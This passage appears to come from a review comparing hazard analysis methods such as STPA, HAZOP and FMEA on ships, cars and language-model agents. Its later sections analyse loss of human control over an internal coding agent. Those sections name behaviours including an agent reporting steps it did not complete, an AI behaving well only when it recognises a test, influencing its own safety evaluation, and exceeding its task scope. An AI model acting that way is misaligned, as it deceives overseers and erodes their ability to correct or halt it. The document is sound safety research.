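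They built the structure in three parts. They took an outline of the ship's functions from their earlier review, which drew on the international convention on seafarers' training and duties. For the organisations above the ship, they used an International Maritime Organization code that sets out what member states must do to implement its rules. For the details of navigation, they questioned five seafarers: two captains with 18 and 20 years at sea, a chief mate, a deck officer and an engineer officer.

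The questions followed the elements of a control loop. For each function, Chaal and colleagues asked what information the seafarers needed, where it came from, what they did as a result, and which equipment or person received the output. They examined a cargo ship on the open sea, with software acting as a virtual captain and a control centre on shore handling emergencies and complicated situations.

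The organisational diagram revealed a problem that analysts would have missed if they had modelled only the ship. A ship answers to the state whose flag it flies, the state whose port it visits and the state whose coast it passes. Nobody had settled which of these would be responsible for the control centre, so Chaal and colleagues had to place it under all three. They suggest that such centres may need a single controller that applies a uniform standard. Without one, the centre might receive conflicting instructions, or each state might assume that another was supervising it.

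The seafarers also identified two functions missing from the earlier outline: checking that a new course does not run the ship aground, and operating the lights that signal the ship's actions to other vessels. Without the first, an action that avoids one hazard can create another, since a ship that turns to avoid a collision may turn towards shallow water.

Other answers led to changes in the connections between functions. The officers said they assess the risk of collision and change course before they know what an object is, so Chaal and colleagues sent data about detected objects directly to the collision-avoidance function, without waiting for another function to identify them. In the Uber vehicle in Tempe, by contrast, the predicted path depended on the class the software had assigned to the object.

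Near the coast, the officers keep lookout mainly with an electronic chart and use binoculars as a check. Farther out, they rely more on radar, especially at night. The functions that detect and identify objects therefore need feedback on visibility and time of day, which a designer working on one sensor at a time might leave out.

Chaal and colleagues did not derive unsafe control actions, and they had not validated the diagrams. They covered only open-sea navigation in detail, not mooring or anchoring. Their method is also better suited to describing what crews do now than to predicting what software might do differently. Seafarers may not mention things they do without thinking, and they have no experience of errors that only a learned vision system would make.

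### DeepSTPA and learned components

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier applications of STPA to systems with learned components. The search found 144 papers, 31 of which applied STPA to such systems, including cars, ships, drones and robots. All 31 analysed the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development. They all treated the learned model as a single component, without analysing its internals.

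The lack of attention to development came more from how researchers used the method than from the method itself. One of the handbook's example control structures covers both development and operation, and its controllers include managers, regulators and engineers. The researchers in the survey had mostly used only the operational part.

Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. It treats developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe, and analysts can trace a fault in the finished system back to the stage where it arose. DeepSTPA also divides the learned model into its layers, much as Qi's earlier HILLS method did for HAZOP.

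DeepSTPA was demonstrated on an automatic emergency braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation, receiving numerical rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, such as collisions. Ordinary STPA can identify one unsafe control action, in which the learned component does not send the correct signal. DeepSTPA adds possible causes of this failure. Some arise during development, such as an incomplete reward or the wrong training settings. Others arise inside the model, such as a layer that extracts too little information from its input or an inaccurate estimate of how much reward an action will bring.

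Qi and colleagues rate their own method, DeepSTPA, as more comprehensive than STPA, but also more difficult, time-consuming and costly. They do not count the additional hazards it found. Modelling more decisions will almost inevitably produce more entries, whether or not those entries make the car safer.

As with HILLS, the entries about development are more convincing than those about layers. Designing a reward is a decision that someone can examine and change, but an inaccurate estimate is a cause of a bad command, so under the handbook's scheme it belongs in a loss scenario. Qi and colleagues suggest remedies for inaccurate estimates, such as varying the training data and replaying past experience, but these are general advice for training almost any such system.

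Even "incomplete reward function design" lacks the context that a well-formed entry needs. A more useful entry would be "the developer does not include a penalty for needless hard braking when the car will drive in traffic with vehicles close behind". Inverting this gives the requirement that the reward must penalise needless hard braking if the car will drive in such traffic, which someone can check before training begins.

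## Studies that applied several methods to the same system

Several research teams have applied more than one hazard analysis method to the same system and compared the results. Nobody has a complete list of the system's hazards, so none of the teams could check their results against one.

A method's recall is the share of a system's hazards that it finds. Because the full set of hazards is unknown, researchers often pool everything that any of the compared methods found and calculate the share of that pool each method found. If every entry in the pool is a real hazard, the pool is no larger than the full set, so this share can overstate a method's recall.

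Suppose a kitchen robot has 100 hazards. One team finds 30 of them and another finds 20, with ten found by both, so the pool contains 40 hazards. Measured against this pool, the first team's recall appears to be 75%, but it is really 30% because both teams missed the other 60 hazards. The pool still correctly shows that the first team found 50% more hazards than the second.

Two older methods appear in these comparisons. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects of each failure on the whole system. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an accident or hazard and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the kitchen example, an FMEA might start with a stove switch that jams in the "on" position, while a fault tree might start with the fire and branch into the two conditions it requires, a lit burner and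 an absent robot.

### Recall in a student experiment

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in Stuttgart use STPA, FMEA and FTA to derive safety requirements for software. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: the doors of a train, the anti-lock brakes of a car, and the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The pairings differed between groups, so each method was used on each system by exactly one group.

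The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group then merged its members' requirements into a single list.

| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage of requirement types | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| FTA | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |

The paper's text reports the coverage values 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 as means, but its results table shows that they are medians.

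Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated recall by dividing the number of requirements found with one method by the total found with all three. The three averages add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again each time another group found it. If so, STPA's recall of 0.443 is its share of all the entries on the groups' lists, including duplicates. Three groups that found the same ten requirements would then each score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. With duplicates removed from the total, each would score 1.

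The differences in recall were statistically significant, and STPA came first on both measures of thoroughness. However, the 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis, produced only nine merged lists, three for each method. The measure of coverage may also have favoured STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, based partly on a classification by Leveson, who developed STPA, and STPA prompts analysts to look for these kinds of flaws.

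### Counts from a lane-centering system

Some studies report how many entries each method produced. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) does so for a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. This study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used HAZOP and STPA to identify hazards, then FMEA and STPA to look for causes. It is the analysis with more than 1,000 causal factors that Hawkins cites.

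| Method | What one entry describes | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A malfunction that leads to a hazard | 113 |
| STPA | An unsafe control action | 48 |
| STPA | A causal factor behind an unsafe control action | 1,005 |
| FMEA | A way for a component or subsystem to fail | 53 |
| FMEA | A fault that could cause such a failure | 211 |
| HAZOP | A hazard of the whole vehicle | 5 |
| STPA | A hazard of the whole vehicle | 6 |

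For the HAZOP, the analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions, giving 168 pairings. They derived 153 malfunctions from the pairings, because some made no sense and others had more than one interpretation. They judged that 113 of these malfunctions could lead to a hazard.

The counts of 113 malfunctions and 1,005 causal factors don't show that STPA found nine times as much, because a single malfunction can have dozens of causes. A malfunction is a way for a function to go wrong, such as calculating a left turn when the car needs to go right. A causal factor is a reason why a command might be unsafe, such as electromagnetic interference that corrupts the car's speed signal.

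HAZOP produced more than twice as many malfunctions as STPA produced unsafe control actions, the closest STPA equivalent. This partly reflects how the analysts counted. In the HAZOP, they treated detecting the left and right lane markings as separate functions, with seven malfunctions each. In the STPA, they used one symbol for either direction of steering and an algorithm to merge unsafe control actions whose contexts could be combined. They also placed some problems at different stages of the two analyses. For example, failing to detect a lane marking is a malfunction in the HAZOP but a possible cause of an unsafe steering command in the STPA.

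STPA's 1,005 causal factors are more comparable to the 211 faults from FMEA, but their number also depends on how finely the analysts divide the causes. Becker and colleagues applied 26 guide words for causes to the components and connections in their diagram. External disturbances and harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle made up 601 of the causal factors. Only 56 were software errors or problems with a process model or its calibration, although STPA's advocates particularly recommend it for finding these.

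Only the hazards of the whole vehicle mean the same thing in both methods, and the two methods produced nearly identical lists of them. STPA identified one more hazard, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering. Becker and colleagues counted this as a case of control passing improperly between the two, which was already on the list, so they ended up with five hazards.

The study considered only malfunctions in the electronics, so it excluded perception errors with other causes, such as poor lighting. The same limit would have excluded the repeated misclassification of Elaine Herzberg by Uber's vehicle in Tempe, because the electronics did not malfunction. The study therefore provides little evidence about which method is better at finding hazards in a system that works as designed.

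### Similar results but different hazards

In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) at the Finnish research centre VTT used separate teams to apply STPA and HAZOP to a planned fleet of driverless carriers that move containers around a port. The carriers would share roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA, led by one who had used it before. Two others, who had several years' experience of HAZOP, applied that method. The teams agreed on a description of the system beforehand, which involved some exchange of ideas, and then worked separately.

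The STPA and HAZOP analyses produced mostly similar scenarios. Heikkilä and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between STPA's four types of unsafe control action and the usual HAZOP guide words. Many of the hazards of autonomous operation came from commands given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, which both methods prompt analysts to consider. HAZOP also lets teams add their own guide words, but this team did not identify any specific to autonomy.

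Heikkilä and colleagues found that the main difference between STPA and HAZOP concerned systems that work as designed, because analysts using HAZOP take the intended behaviour for granted. For example, a carrier might stop exactly where its route requires but hide a cyclist from an approaching truck driver. STPA would prompt the analysts to question the stop, but HAZOP would not. The study also found that STPA draws more attention to surrounding conditions and to whether a controller receives confirmation that its command was carried out.

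They based these judgements on the participants' experience and did not count the hazards. They explain the difference mainly by the theory behind each method and give no example of a hazard that only one team found. Their comparison therefore supports the claim that STPA helps with systems that work as designed, but does not show how much.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) includes the full list of hazards from each method, which makes the overlap easier to examine. The system studied warns a driver of an impending collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already applied STPA to it for an earlier study. A second, who had not seen those results, applied FMEA using the same documents. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. By the definitions used in this report, many of these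 are malfunctions or missing signals rather than states of the whole system.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results, because neither found a type of hazard that the other missed entirely. But the individual hazards often differed. Thirteen of the FMEA entries matched 11 of the STPA entries, since two of the STPA entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. That leaves 11 hazards found only with STPA and eight found only with FMEA, or 30 distinct hazards in total. (The paper's text says that STPA alone found nine, which does not fit its own table of matches.)

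The hazards found only with STPA include three cases of the car braking unnecessarily. Only FMEA found an attacker posing as a sensor and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking.

Deciding which entries matched also required judgement. Sulaman and colleagues treated "erroneous radar and camera", from the FMEA list, and incorrect input from the object detection system, from the STPA list, as different hazards, although that system consists largely of the radar and camera. Counting them as one hazard would have increased the overlap between the lists.

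The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. If FMEA entries that matched the same STPA entry are counted as one, the FMEA analyst found 19 hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of those, or 58%. If the 22 hazards on the STPA list are also 58% of all the hazards in the system, the total is about 38. The two lists contain 30 between them, so both analysts would have missed about eight. The real number is probably higher, because a hazard that is obvious to one analyst is likely to be obvious to the other, which inflates the overlap. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that more experienced analysts could draw up a comprehensive list as a benchmark for later studies. Such a list would be a better substitute for T, although it could also be incomplete.

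These results conflict with the claim in Leveson and Thomas's handbook that STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found, and more, in all the evaluations that compared them. Heikkilä and colleagues, who report this claim, note that the handbook gives no direct references for it. Sulaman and colleagues add that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA were done by people who had developed STPA or helped to develop it. In one such comparison, Fleming and colleagues used STPA to find 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analysis. This is good evidence that STPA can add something, but it does not show what STPA might miss. The FMEA analyst's eight extra hazards are not conclusive either, because each method had only one analyst, and a second person using STPA might have found some of them.

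### Different starting points on an autonomous boat

The results also depend on what each team receives to analyse. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, compared three methods on Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. People still operated it remotely, because it lacked the sensors to track other vessels. The researchers wanted to find both accidents and deliberate attacks, so they used versions of the methods that cover security:

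- **FMVEA**, which extends FMEA to ways an attacker could misuse a component.
- **STPA with STPA-Sec**, which adds attacks to the possible causes of unsafe control actions.
- **CHASSIS**, which uses HAZOP guide words to imagine how the normal use of a system could go wrong or be abused.

FMVEA mostly identified failures of single components, such as a lost communication link. STPA identified more problems in the interactions between components or people, such as somebody setting a route and launch position without the dock's permission while other ships are leaving. CHASSIS helped find problems in the order of operations, as when an operator starts using the boat before completing the safety checks and its components respond late.

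Torkildson and colleagues conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but they do not report how many each method found. They also applied the methods to different material: FMVEA to the boat's onboard computer, STPA to four types of command, and CHASSIS to remote operation. An analysis of the computer alone will naturally find fewer communication problems between the boat and a dock. The researchers used FMVEA first and CHASSIS last, so they may have understood the boat better when they applied the later methods.

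The boat study does identify a plausible weakness in STPA. The analysis can miss a security flaw that never makes a command unsafe, such as poor encryption of stored data, even if the analysts have listed loss of information among the losses. For the calendar agent described earlier, an analysis of its commands to send email might reveal the leak to coworkers but miss an unencrypted copy of the user's diary.

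### Time and expertise

STPA took the longest in the student experiment, averaging 28 minutes more than FTA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore call FTA and FMEA more efficient, but they measured efficiency by time alone. Dividing each method's share of the requirements by its average time reverses the order. STPA produced about 0.38% of the three methods' combined requirements per minute, FMEA 0.35% and FTA 0.26%.

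In the two studies with more experienced analysts, the methods took about the same time, although Sulaman and colleagues only estimated the times afterwards. The boat study recorded hours for each activity, and the longest was drawing the control structure for STPA, which took 30 hours. This work may still be useful while the system is being designed. The STPA team at VTT found it very difficult to draw a control structure without a detailed description of the system, but noted that the attempt can expose undecided parts of the design.

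Heikkilä and colleagues found that a HAZOP team needs less knowledge of its method than an STPA team. Most people can understand the idea of a deviation, and an experienced leader can guide the rest of the team. In STPA, everyone needs to understand terms such as "loss scenario" and the basics of control engineering. However, the students in Stuttgart had two hours of training in each of three methods, and their ratings showed no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use. They applied STPA to small systems with step-by-step instructions and a worked example, whereas the VTT team had to model a whole port operation.

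STPA's fixed wording also makes entries easier for an outsider to follow and to trace back to a loss, while HAZOP records depend more on the writer's habits. But the VTT researchers found that STPA's long entries sometimes hindered group work and made it hard to see the most important problems quickly.

FMEA can rank its entries by a risk score. Sulaman and colleagues multiplied severity, probability and difficulty of detection, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, which tied for the highest score. The attacker posing as a sensor scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, though the consequences could be just as severe. They warn that the score can mislead here. A team that addressed only high-scoring entries would ignore the attacker. The low probability is also a guess, and it could quickly become outdated if somebody published a method for the attack.

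### Comparing analysis with a forbidden list

None of these five studies included a forbidden list, so they do not show how many more hazards HAZOP or STPA would prevent than a list would. Hawkins comes closest to addressing this. He says that the techniques suggested in ISO 26262, a car industry safety standard, include brainstorming, checklists and FMEA, and that none of these has proved particularly effective for autonomous driving because the situations are too numerous and varied, but he cites no study for this. Analysts also use a checklist to remember what to consider, whereas a forbidden list restricts what the vehicle may do.

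A direct comparison would have to test rules, because a forbidden list consists of rules. One team could spend a week writing a list for the kitchen robot while another spent the week on STPA and turned its results into safety constraints. Judges could then describe hazardous situations and check which set of rules would prevent the harm. If they took these situations from injury reports that neither team had seen, the test wouldn't rely only on hazards the teams had found. They would also need to include ordinary tasks, such as chopping onions in an empty kitchen, to measure how often each set of rules blocks harmless tasks.

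## STPA applied to language-model agents and their developers

Engineers specify the inputs and commands of a lane-centering system's controller, so analysts can look them up. A language-model agent and the company that runs it are harder to describe this way.

### When the controller is a language model

An engineer can read the few numbers stored in a cruise controller's process model, but an agent's process model is implicit. It consists of whatever the language model infers from its training and from the text in its context, including its instructions, the user's requests and the results of earlier steps. Analysts can't look up whether the agent currently represents a stove as on or off. They have to infer this from what the agent writes and what it does, which may not agree.

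*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) traces such disagreements to the design of agents. The model expresses its judgements about what is legal or ethical as text, while a separate interface carries out its tool calls. Unless a mechanism links the two, an agent can state a policy correctly and then break it. The paper also argues that a policy does not keep its authority as the agent continues planning, so safety depends on the whole sequence of steps. This fits Anthropic's finding that a reminder about scope became less effective as Mythos 5's own activity pushed it further back.

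An agent's commands are also more open-ended than a brake command, which varies only in strength and timing. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues describe has three tools, but one of them can send any text to anyone. A coding agent can run operating-system commands that copy a file, install a program or delete a database. STPA's four types of unsafe control action still apply, but "the agent runs a command" covers so many different acts that analysts must put nearly all the useful information into the context.

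Engineers already build safe systems with human controllers, whose beliefs they cannot inspect. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) start from twelve common causes of human error and look for an equivalent of each in agents that use generative models. The table gives five of the twelve.

| Human cause | Equivalent in an agent |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | A decision requires more context than the model can process |
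| Complacency | The agent relies on its training despite newer information |
| Distraction | Something in its input draws its attention away from a policy |
| Pressure | It puts speed before accuracy |
| Norms | Norms it absorbed in training conflict with the policies it should follow |

Several of their examples fit into a control loop. An agent can be wrong about what its commands do. If a tool labelled "deliver pizza" fires a cannon, the agent cannot tell from the label. An agent can also give people false feedback, such as by reporting that it completed all five steps of a task when it completed only the first and the last.

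Bellay and colleagues distinguish between correcting the person who made an error, through education or discipline, and changing the surrounding system so that errors are rarer or do less harm. Retraining a model resembles the first response, and they argue that designers of agents should also use the second. They suggest giving each agent a defined role, restricting its inputs and outputs to a specialised language that other software can check, and having it consider what would happen if a planned step failed. The cannon is a good example, since the remedy is to label the tool correctly rather than retrain the agent. However, their position paper reports no experiments, and some of its analogies are loose. For example, they equate a lack of assertiveness with irrelevant output in one place and with losing track of instructions in another.

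People control the agent, so their decisions and their company's rules also belong in the control structure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that an analysis should include as much of a system's development, operation and management as is needed to trace how a loss could occur. The paper criticises approaches to AI that equate safety with better performance and leave responsibility with front-line developers or consumers. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2026) reports that red teams for generative AI concentrate on attacking the model instead of the whole system and do not connect their results to real-world harm.

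### A coding agent inside its developer

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic company that develops advanced AI models and uses one internally as a coding agent. They chose this setting because such an agent can change the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and evaluate it. They reconstructed the company from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, legislation and research.

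They assumed the company already had substantial safeguards. People normally review the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, and they usually have to approve commands that are not on an allowlist. At least some agents run in restricted environments, automated systems monitor their activity, and employees can report concerns. The researchers asked whether people could still lose control, which they define as no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

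They set HAZOP aside without trying it, because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent and does not deal with adversaries. This objection is fair when guide words are applied to the model itself, whose behaviour nobody specifies exactly, but weaker when they are applied to the procedures around it. For example, the rule "A person reviews each change before it enters the codebase" has a clear intent, and the guide words "no", "part of" and "late" all suggest plausible deviations from it. The guide word "perturbed", which Qi and colleagues added, covers adversaries.

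Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and FMEA because these trace harm to failures of individual parts. They also decided against estimating the risk numerically, because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate.

The six losses are those of the company and its executives:

- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity with regard to ethical standards or safety policies
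- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or code

The analysis focuses on intellectual property and human control. It leaves deaths and other harms to society for a higher-level analysis, to keep the system boundary clear. A stolen model therefore counts as lost property, whatever the thief does with it. A regulator who started from deaths might identify different hazards from the same documents.

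The researchers identified eight hazards, labelled H-1 to H-8:

- **H-1:** The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- **H-2:** The company integrates the agent's output without effective independent verification.
- **H-3:** People see critical monitoring data only after automated components alone have filtered it.
- **H-4:** Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
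- **H-5:** The agent has a task beyond the range for which the company has validated it.
- **H-6:** The agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
- **H-7:** The agent has influenced the criteria, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate its safety.
- **H-8:** Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent the company from safely shutting it down or undoing its changes.

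Each of these states can occur without the model misbehaving. An agent can do exactly what its engineers ask and still have too many permissions, or be so embedded in other systems that nobody can safely turn it off.

The links from hazards to losses are of little use for setting priorities here. The researchers drew 37 of the 48 possible links between the eight hazards and the six losses, including one from every hazard to the company's reputation.

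### From mismatched safeguards to a late shutdown

H-4 can arise even when the safeguards don't change, for example when a company upgrades its model but keeps the controls it calibrated for the old one. Carlucci and colleagues derived three constraints from this hazard. The basic constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. If they fall short, the second requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. If losses have already occurred, the third requires the company to halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, and repair the harm. The model may not resume work until the company has validated the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown.

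These constraints are clear about what the company must achieve, but nobody can check whether it has achieved it until the company decides how to measure a model's capabilities and judge whether a safeguard matches them.

The control structure has three controllers. An oversight team responsible for safety and security is at the top, followed by a software engineer and then the agent, which acts on the codebase. Together, the controllers can give seven kinds of command.

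| Controller | Command | One way it can be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight team | Shut down the agent | The team gives the command after the agent has already produced harmful output |
| Oversight team | Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | The team does not do this when the output is harmful |
| Engineer | Shut down the agent | The engineer does this before it is clear that the agent is unresponsive |
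| Engineer | Send instructions by chat | The engineer sends none when the agent is not doing the task as specified |
| Engineer | Change the agent's permissions | The engineer leaves them alone when they exceed what the task requires |
| Agent | Write code | The agent writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task |
| Agent | Run commands on the computer | The agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task |

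The full analysis contains 22 unsafe control actions. Sixteen are things people do or fail to do, and the other six are the agent's. The researchers linked 18 of the 22 to H-4.

They single out the case where the oversight team shuts the agent down too late, and describe several scenarios that could explain it. Someone may recognise the danger at once but have to wait for the company's decision procedure. The warning may sit in a queue or be hard to spot among routine data from other agents. Automated systems may also have already picked up the harmful output, in which case stopping the agent does not stop the harm.

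Each explanation calls for a different remedy. The company could let the person on duty order a shutdown without further approval, but this would not help if the warning never reached her. Faster warnings would not help if the agent's code went live within seconds, although a mandatory delay before release might.

A shutdown can itself be unsafe, for example if the agent has removed the old version of something but not yet created the new one. A false alarm can also make people less willing to order or obey the next shutdown. Shutting an agent down whenever there is doubt is therefore a poor rule unless the company has designed its systems to stop safely at any point.

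The links between entries are not always consistent. The researchers linked H-4 to an oversight team that shuts down a harmful agent too late, but not to one that never shuts it down. Anyone who used the links to collect everything relevant to H-4 would miss the second failure, which is more serious.

The researchers used a language model to help produce about 250 loss scenarios for this small control structure. A separate instance of the model then grouped them into 35 general patterns, because the originals were too detailed to be useful. The researchers warn that the model's help may have influenced which scenarios they considered. They describe the patterns as candidates rather than a complete list, and acknowledge that other analysts might reasonably have drawn a different control structure.

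### Duties with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues also used a companion method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis). Analysts start with an early description of how people intend to run a system, including who may take which actions and what feedback they receive. The analysts then check whether each control loop is complete, whether the controllers' safety responsibilities are adequate, and whether the controllers coordinate with one another.

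AI developers do not publish a single description of this kind, so the researchers compiled one from safety frameworks, company reports and laws. They recorded 21 control relationships and marked an element as absent wherever the sources did not specify it. They found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent.

The sources go into some detail about how developers monitor agents and review their code, but they are much less specific about who makes the decisions. Four control actions have no named executor:

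- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports. The researchers argue that outsiders cannot verify who at these companies is responsible for this work or what information that person receives. They do not conclude that nobody does it, since a company may have assigned it without saying so.

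The sources also describe restricting the agent with access controls, an allowlist of commands, automated tests of code changes, and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs), but they do not specify who writes the policy that each mechanism enforces. If reviewers consider changes to an allowlist one at a time, nobody may notice how permissive it has become.

The researchers also report that the sources name an executive who can expand deployment, by authorising temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Their table of control relationships weakens this claim, because it gives the same executive the power to restrict the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that the sources name nobody who can pause a model already in use.

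A list of forbidden model behaviours could cover some of the study's findings, with entries such as "do not run commands beyond the scope of the task" and "do not write code that contains security vulnerabilities". Others concern what people do and how the company assigns duties, so no entry could cover them. An agent could obey the whole list while running under safeguards meant for a weaker model, with an allowlist that nobody maintains and an oversight team that orders a shutdown an hour too late. The company could write rules for itself, but many would require someone to act, for example by verifying the agent's code before integrating it, and each of these would need a named person to carry it out.

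### Prompts for finding causes

Analysts who know little about AI may overlook AI-specific causes when they write loss scenarios. In their paper on loss of control, Barrett and colleagues provide a table of such causes, which analysts can use much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. The table covers a simple loop in which people control a system that contains an AI, and it links characteristics of AI, such as deception or rapid change through updates, to the parts of the loop they can disrupt.

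Many of the causes are flaws in people's process model of the AI. They may overestimate its capabilities and give it work it cannot do. They may also underestimate its capabilities and leave it under safeguards designed for a weaker system, which can lead to H-4. Their tests may not distinguish the goal they intended from a similar one that training rewarded. An AI that can recognize tests may behave well only during them.

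Other causes lie in how people make decisions. They may know they should take a system offline but refuse because revenue or an essential service depends on it. They may also relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, mistaking luck for evidence that the safeguard was never needed.

The table also includes a case in which the AI is right to disobey a command because it recognises that obeying would breach a safety constraint. Requiring the agent to follow every command would prevent such refusals, but without that requirement, people need some way to distinguish a justified refusal from an AI pursuing its own goals.

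Barrett and colleagues arranged their entries in two directions, so that someone analysing a particular system can start from an effect and look for its causes, while a regulator can start from a characteristic such as deception and see what it might lead to.

The demonstration of the table uses an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. The hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged messages, but if they miscalculate the error rate, they may leave a poor agent in service. They may also add a keyword to the agent's instructions and unexpectedly make it worse at detecting threats overall. Adding a word to a simple keyword filter wouldn't change how it treats other messages, so an analyst used to such filters might not think of this scenario.

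The researchers found the table straightforward to apply, though they tried it on an example they had invented. It covers only one simple loop during normal operation and leaves out systems with several interacting agents. They did not compare it with other methods. Every entry has the same placeholder hazard, "system safety constraint X not met", so analysts must supply the context themselves. This makes the table more useful for explaining an unsafe control action than for discovering one.

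In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI company's internal research agent and found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

### Agents already in use

Analysts have also begun to apply STPA to more specific products. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposes it for software that contains language models, partly because these models are unpredictable. Charnetzki (2025) describes its use in testing a system that retrieves documents to help a language model answer questions. Its hazards include undetected poor output and users who rely on the system too much or too little.

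*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that itself uses language models for hazard analysis. The controllers include the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The analysis led to 21 principles for the tool's work and eight for the machinery around it, each enforced at a specific point in the code. Some of the supporting evidence comes from running the tool on its own design, which is a weak check because models that overlook a type of hazard in other systems may also overlook it in their own tool.

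STPA work on physical robots is less advanced. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a safety supervisor that Amazon Robotics derived with STPA, but the supervisor is still a proposal under development and does not concern language-model agents.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that investigates faults in Google's live services and selects repairs. It carries out repairs for minor incidents itself and asks an engineer to approve critical ones. One possible repair is to "drain a cell", which removes a group of servers from the system that distributes traffic. This may be safe under normal conditions but risky when regional demand is at its peak.

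Separate software therefore checks each repair against current conditions, including the spare capacity, before allowing it. If the risk looks too high, the software withdraws the agent's authority to act alone and passes the decision to an engineer. This is close to what the second constraint for H-4 requires, since the system detects that the usual safeguards may not be enough and restricts the agent. Engineers can also pause every agent's actions at once with an emergency control.

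Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not mention STPA, although Google reports elsewhere that its reliability engineers use it on software systems. They also do not report how many hazardous repairs these checks have stopped. But AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and Google records every run, so its engineers can compare what the agent did with what an expert would have done.

Carlucci and colleagues had no such records, so they worked from published descriptions and did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice. For the same reason, they did not rank the hazards by severity or likelihood. AI developers could supply some of the missing data, such as how long it takes to intervene after an alert or how much agent-written code each reviewer has to check. Since some of these figures could help an attacker, the researchers recommend publishing only summaries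 and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

Neither they nor Barrett and colleagues tested whether the hazards they described later occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that incident analysis is still at an early stage in AI safety, and points out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. A test would also require narrower predictions. H-4 is so broad that almost any serious incident would seem to confirm it, including the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. It is more useful to predict that the oversight team will receive its warning only after the agent's code has gone live, because a company's own records could prove that wrong.

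## Hazards that HAZOP and STPA miss

HAZOP and STPA also rely on lists that people wrote. HAZOP teams work through a set of guide words, and STPA analysts work through four types of unsafe control action. If a forbidden list misses hazards its author didn't think of, these methods might fail in the same way.

HAZOP and STPA miss hazards in anything the analysts leave out of their description of the system, because they apply guide words only to the pipes, steps or commands they have described. Forbidden lists fail for a different reason: they name things to avoid, such as a knife, so each new danger needs a new entry. Because a guide word names a way of going wrong, it can reveal dangers that nobody had in mind when it was written. For example, "late" wasn't written for calendar agents, but it leads analysts to the notice that reaches coworkers after their meeting has moved. The guide words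 are also a list, though, and sometimes need additions, as when Qi and colleagues added "perturbed" to cover tampered data.

### What the completeness claims cover

Leveson and Thomas call STPA's four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". Their reasoning is that a controller either gives a command or doesn't. If it does, the command can be wrong in itself, come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. HAZOP comes with no such claim, since each team chooses its own guide words.

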